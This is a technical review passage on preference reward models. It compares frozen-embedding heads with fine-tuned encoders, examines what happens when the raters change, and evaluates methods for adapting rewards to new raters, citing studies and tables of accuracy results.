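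To compare the objectives, the researchers generated responses with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. All the embeddings came from frozen Gemma 2B. They used larger reward models in place of human raters, with errors more likely when two responses had similar scores. Each head then chose the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and they measured how much the gold reward improved. They ran more than 12,000 configurations.

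The classifiers generally did better, especially with noisy labels, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Kirin's results suggest the choice between them matters little for linear heads on human choices. A head trained on separate replies ranked 60.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 61.5% for one trained on embedding differences, and the confidence interval for the gap includes zero.

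Sun, Shen and Ton also found that heads improved substantially when the two answers in each training pair answered different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt are often so similar that comparing them reveals little. A reward model can score any two answers, but a person would have to decide, for example, whether a recipe is better than some tax advice, and the experiment does not show whether people could do this consistently.

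### Small heads against much larger reward models

In their study of reused embeddings, Sun and colleagues trained two kinds of head, a three-layer network and LightGBM, on frozen Gemma 2B embeddings. With simulated labels, the heads beat a reward model based on GPT-2 at every level of label noise and every dataset size. On harmlessness prompts, they also did about as well as the fine-tuned Gemma 2B at every noise level and dataset size. Averaging the scores of ten heads improved the results, except when about 95% of the labels were correct. This takes little compute, since a LightGBM head trains in eight seconds on a CPU.

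Better evidence about human choices comes from work on images. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a two-layer network on frozen CLIP-H, an encoder that learned to match images with their captions, and can give each rater a personal mix of shared reward functions. The paper compares PAL with PickScore, a fine-tuned CLIP-H reward model, on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images. The PAL head has 6.3 million parameters and was trained on one consumer graphics card, while PickScore has 986 million parameters and was trained on eight data-centre GPUs.

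On the test set from the first version of Pick-a-Pic, PickScore reached 71.9% accuracy and the PAL head 71.1%. On fresh pairs from the second version, with both models trained on the first, PAL reached 70.0% and PickScore 68.0%. The paper's headline 2.5-point lead comes from a PAL head trained on the newer data. Freezing the encoder therefore caused little or no loss of accuracy in these tests.

Without a trained head, CLIP-H scores an image by the similarity between the image's embedding and the prompt's. This predicted only 59.2% of choices in the first test set, so similarity is evidently a poor guide to what people like. A head trained on the same embedding did 12 points better by using other information in it. How well a frozen embedding predicts preferences can therefore depend heavily on how the score is computed from it.

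Chen and colleagues also found that 58% of the second version's test pairs overlapped with the first version's training and validation data. The head trained on the first version scored 79.3% on those pairs, nine points higher than on the rest. Ignoring the overlap would have made the models look much better than they are.

PAL's text results are weaker evidence. The experiment used Reddit posts and summaries, but the preference labels were artificial. One group of simulated users always preferred longer summaries, and the other always preferred shorter ones. PAL's reported accuracy was 92.8% when the encoder, the small language model OPT-350M, was trained along with the head, and 79.5% when the encoder was frozen. Chen and colleagues report that a head on another frozen encoder, DistilBERT, matched the best earlier method. But a head can do well on this test by detecting length, so these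 results don't measure how well PAL predicts human judgements of summaries.

### Why fine-tuning can damage a good embedding

Freezing the embeddings could be more attractive when the prompts and responses differ from those in the training data. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues showed in theory and on image tasks that fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features and make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs. The distortion arises because a new head usually starts with random weights.

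Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one tracking accuracy and the other an irrelevant formatting detail. The preferred answer is at (3, 1) and the rejected answer is at (2, 2). The random head has weights (0.1, 1), so it mostly measures formatting. The preferred answer therefore scores 0.9 lower than the rejected one, and the head gives the rater's choice a probability of only 29%.

If the encoder is frozen, training can change only the head. It moves the head's weights in the direction (1, −1), towards accuracy and away from formatting. If the encoder can also change, the gradient pushes the preferred answer's embedding in the direction of the head's current weights and the rejected answer's embedding in the opposite direction. This push is ten times as large on the formatting coordinate as on the accuracy coordinate. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the embeddings, the difference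 between them changes from (1, −1) to about (1.14, 0.42). The head then scores the preferred answer higher even with its original random weights, because the encoder has changed the irrelevant formatting coordinate to fit the label.

Fine-tuning changes an encoder's embeddings only indirectly, through its weights, so the effect on a new output's embedding depends on how much that output resembles the training data. The embeddings of familiar outputs shift to suit the head, but those of unfamiliar outputs may hardly shift, or may shift differently, and the head then scores them wrongly. One remedy is to fit the head before unfreezing the encoder, so that the early gradients are no longer random.

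### Results on unfamiliar prompts and responses

Yang and colleagues tested this idea by training reward models on preference data from Unified-Feedback and evaluating them on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbot answers. Besides the frozen and fine-tuned models, they tried a compromise that trains the encoder but keeps its original text-generation head. It adds a loss that is lower when that head gives preferred responses high probability. The encoder then has to remain useful for generating text while it learns to predict preferences, which limits how far its features can drift.

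All the models in this table start from Gemma-2B-it, and the figures are percentages of comparisons ranked correctly:

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Regularised | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
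| 40,000 | Regularised | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Regularised | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the frozen model does better on unfamiliar data when trained on 8,000 pairs, and that this shows fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features. The evidence is weak because the frozen model scores higher only on HHH-Alignment, where its 3.7-point lead amounts to about eight of 221 comparisons. On MT-Bench the two models are level. With 40,000 or more training pairs, the fine-tuned model scores higher on all three datasets.

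The frozen model also gains little from more data. Fifty times as many comparisons raise its accuracy on Unified-Feedback by 1.6 points, compared with 6 points for the fine-tuned model. More labels of the same kind would probably not help this head much. The limit seems to be the embedding or how this head uses it.

The regularised model scores highest in every comparison, beating ordinary fine-tuning by as much as 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment. This supports protecting pretrained features, but not freezing them completely. The results also seem at odds with those of Sun and colleagues, whose frozen heads matched or beat fine-tuned models when labels were scarce. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned model was already 4 points ahead on familiar data at 8,000 pairs. Simulated labels may be easier to recover from a frozen embedding than real feedback, though the two studies also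 used different heads and measures.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The study trained Llama reward models on the HelpSteer3 dataset, froze them, and fitted the same kind of linear head to each using reliable labels. Heads on models trained with ANCHOR, a method designed to preserve the pretrained representation, beat those on naively trained models by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3 and, without further training, by 4.9 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. These encoders had already been through reward-model training, so the experiment shows that some fine-tuning methods do less damage than others, but not that an untouched encoder would have been better.

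Accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks may also be the wrong target. When Li and colleagues retrained their heads on verified outputs from the policy, the heads became better at selecting captions but worse on the benchmark. They recommend testing a reward model on samples from the policy it will judge.

### Does the encoder need to have seen preference data?

So far, training the encoder on preferences seems to make little difference to how well a head performs. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation*, heads on plain pretrained language models were mostly within 3 points of heads on the same models after preference optimisation. Chen and colleagues also tried their image head on PickScore's embeddings, which already reflected human choices, and it reached 70.2% on the fresh pairs, against 70.5% with plain CLIP-H. This suggests that most of the preference information a small head can use is already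 in the encoder before preference training.

A head still needs labels to find that information, and a different kind of unlabelled pretraining doesn't remove the need. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, POLAR, by further training an ordinary language model on 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 other models and checkpoints. It learned to recognise whether two texts came from the same model, a task that needs no human judgements but doesn't teach it which answers people like. Dou and colleagues therefore consider a second stage of training on human rankings essential. Both stages update all of POLAR's weights, so it is not a frozen-embedding model.

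Given the answer people ranked highest as a reference, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR identified which of the next two they had ranked higher 81.0% of the time on science and technical questions. The best conventional reward model did so 54.8% of the time, even though Dou and colleagues tested each competitor with and without the reference and kept the better result.

When Dou and colleagues skipped the extra pretraining and trained only on the human rankings, the reward models remained competitive at predicting preferences, so the extra pretraining was not the main reason for this accuracy. However, the models were noticeably worse as training signals. Policies trained against the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 60.8% across 20 benchmarks, compared with 63.2% when the reward model had the extra pretraining, from a starting point of 56.5%. Two reward models can therefore predict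 held-out choices about equally well and still differ in how much they improve a policy.

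## What happens when the raters change

A developer may fit a reward model to one group's choices and then use it, unchanged, for people who contributed no training data. The new raters may care about the same features but weigh them differently, with one group giving more weight to accuracy and the other to brevity. If so, the embedding still contains all the relevant information, and a new head can fix the problem.

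New raters may also use a rating scale differently, such as by scoring every answer ten points higher. This matters if the developer trains the head on numerical ratings, but much less if the developer trains it on comparisons. Finally, new raters may care about something the embedding leaves out. Only this last problem comes from the encoder, and no new head can fix it.

### The same features, weighed differently

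In the earlier pair of answers, one is more accurate but shorter, and the embedding difference is (1, −1). Members of group A have the weights (2, 0), so they care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate answer 88% of the time. Members of group B have the weights (0, 2), so they care only about length and choose it 12% of the time.

If 80% of the training raters belong to A, the pooled preference for the accurate answer is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.73. A reward model that fits this perfectly scores the accurate answer about 0.99 higher than the other. If only 20% of the new raters belong to A, the pooled preference falls to 0.27. The reward model still scores the accurate answer higher, although the new raters usually choose the other one. Its average log loss on this pair rises from 0.58 to 1.04, which is worse than the 0.69 from scoring both answers equally.

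More training data from the original raters would not help, because the model already fits them perfectly. The developer could refit the head to the new population's choices. Reweighting the old comparisons also works if the developer knows which group each training rater belongs to. In this example, each comparison from B would need 16 times the weight of one from A. The few members of B in the training data would then have a lot of influence, so they would need to be typical of their group.

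Changing the raters does no harm on pairs where the groups agree. If one answer were more accurate and longer, with a difference of (1, 1), each group would prefer it 88% of the time, so the mix of groups would not matter. *CoPL* (2025) reports a similar pattern for two simulated groups of users. A reward model with no information about the user ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly when the groups agreed on the label, but only 49.9% when they disagreed.

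A test on new raters can miss this problem if they come from the same population. With another sample that is 80% A, average accuracy on the example pair stays at 73%. But accuracy is 88% for members of A and 12% for members of B, so developers should check accuracy for each rater as well as the average.

### Generous and strict raters

Suppose one rater gives good answers 60 points out of 100 and bad answers 40, while another gives 90 and 70. They agree about which answers are better, but a head fitted to their pooled ratings would treat the second rater's bad answers as better than the first rater's good ones. It might then learn to reward whatever topics the generous rater asked about. Comparisons avoid this because a rater's generosity cancels out when the same rater judges both answers.

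Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured these differences in PRISM, where participants score answers from 0 to 100. Raj adapted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with LoRA on the pooled PRISM preferences, so the encoder was not frozen. The next step was to relate the model's reward r to each rater's scores:

rating = α × r + β

The offset β measures how generous the rater is, and the slope α is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. Estimates for a rater with few ratings are noisy, so Raj moves them towards the population average. The estimate from the rater's own ratings gets the weight τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the variance of the noise in this rater's estimate.

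With one offset and slope shared by all 1,394 raters, the typical error on held-out ratings was 25.5 points. Giving each rater their own offset and slope lowered it to 23.3 points, an 8.6% reduction. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting for differences in generosity, which would have cancelled anyway in a head trained on comparisons.

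The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.3% with or without the individual adjustments, because an adjustment changes the order of a rater's scores only if its slope is negative, and only one rater had a negative slope.

A rater may have a low slope because they give most answers similar scores, or because the reward model predicts their tastes badly. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to differences in raters' values, so part of what looks like a calibration problem is disagreement about which answers are good.

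Demographic information would not help much in estimating a new rater's scale. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically significant relationship with either parameter after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. The method needs ratings from the new rater. It did worse than the population average with around three ratings and beat it only from about five.

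### Missing from the embedding or from the data

A change of raters can expose a gap in the embedding. Suppose the original raters don't care whether an answer mentions religion, and the embedding doesn't encode this. Two answers that differ only in this respect get the same score, so the reward model predicts that each will be chosen 50% of the time. That prediction is correct for the original raters, who choose each answer half the time.

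If new raters prefer the religious answer 88% of the time, the prediction is still 50%. The embedding loss on these pairs rises from zero to about 0.33, and no head can reduce it. Embedding loss therefore depends on the raters as well as the encoder, so an encoder that is good enough for one population may not be for another.

The training data can cause the same symptom if the answers in each pair never differ in religious content, even when the embedding represents that content well. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this happens in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday questions. They had selected the answers to express different values, such as a religious or a secular response to someone struggling with a loss. People's preferences varied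 widely within every country.

Language models produced much less variety. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across 21 models, included an answer that expressed traditional values. Choices within the other sets can't reveal who prefers a traditional answer. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values in a single response raised the figure to 60%.

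Zhang and colleagues then tried to teach language models these preferences with four methods, one based on prompting and three on fine-tuning. All four did poorly with PRISM's original answers and much better with the more varied sets. Zhang and colleagues did not test heads on frozen embeddings, but a head also can't learn from differences that are absent from its training pairs.

A developer can separate these causes by collecting varied comparisons from the new raters and fitting a new head to the same frozen embeddings. If the new head predicts their choices well, the embedding was adequate. If it fails but a fine-tuned encoder trained on the same comparisons succeeds, the embedding or the head is probably too limited. Trying a more flexible head on the frozen embeddings can help show which.

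### More comparisons or more raters

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between predicting new choices by raters already seen and predicting choices by anyone in the population. They analyse how the second kind of prediction depends on the number of raters, m, and the number of comparisons from each rater, n.

Let L_train be a predictor's average loss on the training comparisons, and L_pop its expected loss over the whole population of raters. The loss is capped and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ,

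|L_pop − L_train| ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W measures how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same rater, averaged over raters. B measures how much the average loss varies from one rater to another.

The important part is W/n + B. The training loss is an average over m raters with n comparisons each, so its variance is

W/(mn) + B/m

Collecting more comparisons from the same raters reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Even with unlimited comparisons, the developer would know only how well the predictor suits these m people, who may not be typical.

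If the total number of comparisons, mn, is fixed, the first term of the bound is fixed too, and B/m is smallest when m is as large as possible. The best plan under the bound is therefore to collect one comparison from each of mn raters.

As an illustration, take W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
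| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |

With these values, a thousand people who judge one pair each give a better guarantee than a hundred people who judge pairs forever.

The bound is conservative, so these numbers are not estimates of the expected error. If every rater had the same average loss, B would be zero and the true gap would shrink to zero as n grew, but the inequality used in the proof would still give a bound of 0.025 for 100 raters. The bound also assumes the predictor was chosen in advance. For a trained model, Barreto and colleagues prove a similar bound that grows with the complexity of the set of possible predictors.

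Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that collecting one comparison per rater may require more people than can feasibly be recruited. A single choice also reveals little about a rater's tastes, which matters for reward models that adapt to each rater, like the one they propose.

Adding raters can't raise the accuracy ceiling set by disagreement either. In the 80/20 example, the ceiling on the contested pair is 73% for a shared reward and 88% for a model that is given the rater's group. In experiments with simulated raters, Barreto and colleagues found that an unadapted reward model predicted new raters' choices better when the raters' tastes were more alike. They trained the whole network, so the experiments did not test a frozen encoder.

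### When the new raters come from another population

The bound's most important assumption is that the training raters are a random sample of the people whose choices the model will later predict. If that population changes, the bound no longer applies, even if more raters are recruited from the original population.

In the 80/20 example, the perfectly fitted reward has an average loss of 0.43 for members of A and 1.19 for members of B. With enough raters from the original population, the developer can estimate the overall loss of 0.58 as precisely as they like. But when A's share falls from 80% to 20%, the loss rises by 0.6 × (1.19 − 0.43), or about 0.45, however many raters the training data included.

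Reporting the loss separately for each group would let a developer calculate the loss for any new mix of those groups, as long as preferences within each group stay the same. A developer could also train for the worst case among populations similar to the original one. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do this for language models trained directly on preferences and report better results when preferences shift. Such training protects only against shifts within the range the developer allows for.

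### Tests on new raters

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually direct test with a frozen encoder. They used embeddings from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a language model already trained as a reward model, and data from Community Alignment, the large preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with their more varied answers.

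A single linear reward fitted to 140 raters ranked 66.6% of pairs correctly for 60 other raters, compared with 63.8% for Skywork's original head. This average lead of 2.9 points is almost the same as the 3-point lead on raters who had contributed training data.

In another test, they divided 941 raters into two halves and fitted a reward to each. The first half's reward ranked 67.0% of the second half's held-out pairs correctly, against 67.2% for the second half's own reward. The two sets of weights pointed in different directions (cosine 0.37), but the two rewards' scores had a correlation of 0.92. Presumably the answers in the dataset hardly vary along many of the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, so the weights there barely affect the scores. The two rewards could disagree more about unusual answers.

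These results are encouraging, but all the raters came from one dataset, so they were close to the case that the Barreto bound covers. Some sets of answers in Community Alignment also had ten or more raters, so some of the new raters' test pairs may have appeared in training with another person's label.

A reward fitted to one dataset's raters did much worse on another dataset. On PRISM, a reward fitted to PRISM raters reached 63.3% accuracy, 4 points above the original head. On Community Alignment, the PRISM reward reached only 59.8%, nearly 4 points below the original head. A reward fitted to Community Alignment reached 70.5% there on a single split, but repeated fits averaged about 67%.

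Since all three rewards used the same frozen encoder, the embedding evidently contained information that the PRISM weights did not use. The prompts and answers changed along with the raters, so this does not show that the raters' preferences were different. A clean test would have both groups of raters judge the same pairs.

Studies with fine-tuned encoders also find modest accuracy on new raters. Raj trained the PRISM reward model on 1,113 participants and tested it on 278 others. It ranked 64.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 68.3% in the calibration experiment. This gap does not measure how much accuracy drops on new raters, because most people in the calibration experiment had also helped to train the reward model.

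Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, divided PRISM participants by country. They tested two existing reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, before and after fine-tuning on preferences from each country. The test participants were different from those who supplied the fine-tuning data. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

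| Country | OpenAssistant, unadapted | OpenAssistant, fine-tuned | Tülu 3, unadapted | Tülu 3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
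| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

Without adaptation, both models were barely better than chance for Mexico. Fine-tuning on Mexican preferences raised OpenAssistant's accuracy by 9 points but hardly changed Tülu 3's. Accuracy for Chile was low with OpenAssistant but not with Tülu 3, even without adaptation, so low accuracy for a country may reflect a weak reward model more than unusual preferences. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also found that the rewards given on PRISM differed between reward models by a statistically significant amount.

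The country figures are also uncertain because they come from so few participants. Oh and colleagues included countries with just over 20 participants and held out about 15% of them for testing, so some test groups may have contained only three or four people. Hundreds of comparisons from so few raters can't establish what a country prefers, for the reason Barreto and colleagues give. The wide variation within countries that Zhang and colleagues found makes such small samples even less reliable.

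### Preferences stated in the prompt

Some benchmarks test for diverse preferences without recruiting different raters. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) used language models to write four answers to each of 1,097 tasks, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each answer, a language model then wrote a prompt that made that answer the most suitable of the four. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

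A reward model that scored the answers without using the prompt would rank half of the pairs correctly. Each answer is the right one for one of the four prompts. The top-ranked answer would win all three comparisons on its own prompt, the second would win two, the third would win one and the fourth would win none, for a total of 6 out of 12. The model would also choose the best of the four answers 25% of the time.

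Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The model with the highest pair accuracy ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly, and a different model chose the best answer most often, 49.3% of the time. The models therefore used the stated preferences, but not reliably. Across three paraphrases of a prompt, the model with the highest pair accuracy kept all four answers in the same order only 58% of the time.

The benchmark tested existing reward models, not heads fitted to a frozen encoder, but it suggests that a frozen encoder used with a linear head needs to embed each answer together with the prompt. A linear head can reverse its ranking of two answers only if the difference between their embeddings changes with the prompt. If the encoder embeds each answer separately from the prompt, that difference is fixed, and no choice of weights lets the head reverse the ranking.

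RMGAP measures how well reward models respond to preferences that a user states explicitly. It includes no human raters, and real users often leave their preferences unstated. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this harder case by withholding the user's profile from the reward models. The best models still reached 70–75%, while a model given the user's actual criteria reached 98–99%.

The benchmark's creators attribute the surprisingly high scores without profiles to the overlap between personal and general criteria, since most people like clear, constructive answers. The same overlap may explain much of the 64–67% accuracy on new raters in PRISM and Community Alignment. If so, these shared rewards work for new raters mainly because they capture preferences that most raters share, and they could still fail on pairs where raters disagree.

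## Adapting the reward to a new rater from a few choices

If a shared reward fails on pairs where raters disagree, giving each rater their own head could help, but a new rater may be willing to judge only ten pairs of answers. That is too few to determine the 4,096 weights of a linear head on a 4,096-number embedding. Many different heads would fit all ten choices but rank other answers differently.

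Methods for adapting to new raters usually assume that people's tastes differ in only a few ways. The developer first uses the choices of many raters to learn a reward basis, a small set of reward functions that all raters share. Each rater's reward is a weighted mix of these functions. The developer then freezes the basis, so a new rater's choices only need to determine a few weights.

### Learning the basis and fitting a newcomer

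Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, build the basis on a frozen encoder. The reward for rater i is

pᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · R(x, y), where R(x, y) = A φ(x, y)

The matrix A has B rows, each a linear head on the embedding, so R(x, y) is a list of B scores. The vector wᵢ holds rater i's B weights, which can't be negative and must add up to one. With five basis rewards and a 4,096-number embedding, A has 20,480 weights and each extra rater adds five.

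Training fits A and every rater's weights together by minimising

Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σ −log σ(wᵢ · A d)

The inner sum covers rater i's nᵢ comparisons, and d is the embedding difference. Dividing by nᵢ gives each rater equal influence, however many choices they made. This problem is not convex, because it multiplies two unknowns, A and wᵢ. For a new rater, A is fixed and A d is a list of B known numbers, so finding the new rater's w is a small logistic regression, which is convex.

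Each personal reward is still a linear head on φ, and the basis only restricts which heads a new rater can get. The basis rewards need not match recognisable tastes, such as a liking for short answers. Eldagla and colleagues point out that if the weights can take any values, a developer can replace the basis rewards with invertible mixtures of them and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing anyone's reward.

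### Four choices by hand

Suppose the basis has one reward for accuracy and one for length, and a newcomer's weights are a and 1 − a. The newcomer makes four choices:

| Choice | Preferred answer's lead on accuracy | Its lead on length | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 3a − 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 3a − 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 − 3a |

After three choices, the best fit is a = 1, because a higher a makes choices 1 and 3 more probable. Choice 2 has no effect, since the preferred answer scores 1 higher on both rewards and the score difference is therefore 1 for any weights. In choice 4, the rater prefers the longer, less accurate answer, which lowers the best fit to a ≈ 0.69.

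Suppose the newcomer cares only about accuracy, so the true a is 1. They would still make choice 4 about 27% of the time, because Bradley-Terry choices are noisy. That one choice can reverse later predictions. If an answer leads by 1 on accuracy and trails by 3 on length, this person would choose it 73% of the time, but the fitted reward gives it a probability of 44%.

### What each method freezes

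The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues has almost the same form as LoRe, but trains the whole encoder along with the basis and freezes both only when adapting to a new rater. Its weights can also be negative, so it can represent someone who dislikes what others like. Eldagla and colleagues tested the effect of negative weights on simulated raters with opposing tastes. With a single basis reward, LoRe ranked 50.9% of pairs correctly, while a version with signed weights ranked 89.0% correctly. With two basis rewards, LoRe did as well as the signed version, since one reward could be the reverse of the other.

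PAL, by Chen and colleagues, replaces weighted scores with distances in one of its two versions. Each rater has an ideal point aᵢ, and an output scores higher the closer it lies to that point:

r(x, y) = −‖f(φ(x, y)) − f(aᵢ)‖², where aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢₖpₖ

The function f is a small trained network. The points p₁ to pₖ are prototypes that all raters share, and a new rater's choices determine only the k mixing weights. An ideal point can represent a preference for medium-length answers, which a linear head can't do if the embedding records only length. In PAL's other version, the rater's weights mix directions that depend on the prompt. Bose and colleagues note that this version is a special case of a reward basis.

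Variational methods skip the fitting step. In variational preference learning (VPL), introduced by Poddar and colleagues in 2024, a trained network converts a rater's earlier choices into a code, which the reward model takes as an extra input. According to Barreto and colleagues, the original test included no new raters, because the same four simulated raters supplied the training and test data. They report that VPL reached 61.5% accuracy in that test and that their own model reached 61.6% under a similar procedure.

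*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with a reward basis. Its network turns each of a newcomer's choices into an estimate of the person's tastes, with a variance that represents the estimate's uncertainty. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. For example, an estimate of 1 with variance 1 and an estimate of 3 with variance 4 combine to 1.4 with variance 0.8. The distance from the combined estimate to each basis reward's position determines the newcomer's weights.

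The predictions also move closer to 50% when the basis rewards disagree. If two equally weighted basis rewards give an answer leads of 3 and −1, the mean lead is 1, which would normally give a probability of 73%, but the method lowers it to 65%.

| Method | Encoder while learning the basis | Computed from a newcomer's choices |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Frozen | Non-negative weights, by a convex fit |
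| Reward-feature model | Trained | Signed weights, by a convex fit |
| PAL | Frozen or trained | Non-negative weights on prototypes, by gradient descent |
| VPL | Frozen or trained | A code, from one pass through a network |
| Variational reward factorisation | Trained | Non-negative weights, from one pass through a network |

Lee and colleagues found a new rater's weights in 0.6 milliseconds without fitting them, compared with 83–114 milliseconds for methods that use gradient descent. Neither figure includes the time to run the encoder on the new rater's choices.

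### Large gains for simulated raters

PersonalLLM, a popular benchmark, has eight answers to each prompt, and ten existing reward models score every answer. Researchers simulate a rater by drawing ten random weights, one for each reward model, which determine the rater's overall score for each answer. The rater prefers the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

Bose and colleagues created 1,000 raters for training and 1,000 new raters who each supplied nine choices. In the most diverse setting, a single shared reward ranked 86.3% of pairs correctly for the training raters and 86.4% for the new ones, while LoRe reached 94.3% and 93.3%. With the same numbers of raters and choices, Lee and colleagues report 90.3% and 90.5% for a shared reward, and 95.6% and 95.1% for variational reward factorisation. When they reran LoRe with a fine-tuned encoder, it reached 89.4% and 88.6%, slightly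 below their shared reward.

These raters satisfy the central assumption by construction, because each one mixes the same ten rewards. In the most diverse setting, almost every rater follows just one of the ten, so a new rater's nine choices only need to identify which one. The benchmark can test whether a method finds this structure, but it is not evidence that real people's preferences have it.

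Barreto and colleagues ran a harder test. Each simulated rater liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and the model had to learn the features from choices. They trained it on 60 raters and tested it on 500 new ones. The shared reward reached 62.6% on the new raters. The adapted reward reached 70.5% after ten choices from each new rater and 76.6% after 30.

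They also used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people, eight on one dataset and ten on another. Each in turn served as the new rater and supplied 50 choices. Adaptation matched or beat the shared reward in most cases, but the researchers had kept only pairs on which at least three of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the gains would be smaller on ordinary data.

PAL's summary experiment also used simulated raters, who preferred either long or short summaries. After ten choices from each newcomer, PAL with a frozen encoder reached 74.7% on newcomers, against 79.5% on seen raters. A language model trained with DPO on everyone's choices reached 55.4% on newcomers. With only two opposite types of rater, a shared reward is unlikely to predict both well, and a newcomer's type is easy to infer from their first few choices.

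### Small gains for real people

The best-known result on real people is probably wrong. Bose and colleagues split PRISM into 643 seen raters and 643 newcomers, with about four choices from each newcomer. They reported that LoRe scored 71.0% on both groups, while a shared reward scored 64.0% on seen raters and 61.0% on newcomers.

Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the encoder with stray brackets and quotation marks. A head could use this punctuation to pick the preferred answer. When they corrected the format, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the encoder's original reward head. The LoRe researchers told them privately that the error had affected the published accuracies. It is unclear how much of the 71.0% is due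 to the error, because the uncorrected code gave a much higher figure.

Two other groups have rerun LoRe and its rivals on real raters. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, used frozen Skywork embeddings, as Bose and colleagues had. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model. Both tested PRISM, with over 600 raters in each group, and TL;DR, in which people choose between summaries of Reddit posts. TL;DR had 20 seen raters and 20 newcomers, who supplied 50 choices each. On PRISM, the newcomers in Lee and colleagues' test supplied about ten. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly for seen raters and then for newcomers:

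| Method | PRISM, frozen encoder | TL;DR, frozen encoder | PRISM, fine-tuned | TL;DR, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 64.3 / 64.2 | 68.1 / 68.2 | 60.0 / 60.2 | 61.5 / 60.4 |
| VPL | 64.6 / 64.0 | 67.7 / 67.9 | 59.6 / 58.8 | 58.7 / 56.7 |
| PAL | 61.7 / 61.4 | 66.3 / 66.7 | 60.8 / 60.8 | 61.7 / 60.6 |
| LoRe | 63.0 / 63.1 | 68.5 / 68.8 | 60.4 / 59.7 | 62.3 / 61.0 |
| Meta-learned weights | 64.8 / 64.9 | 69.0 / 69.5 | – | – |
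| Variational factorisation | – | – | 62.1 / 61.6 | 63.3 / 62.4 |

For new raters, the three older methods never beat the shared reward by more than 0.6 points and often score below it. The two newest methods lead by 0.7 to 2 points, but the researchers who developed each one also ran the comparison.

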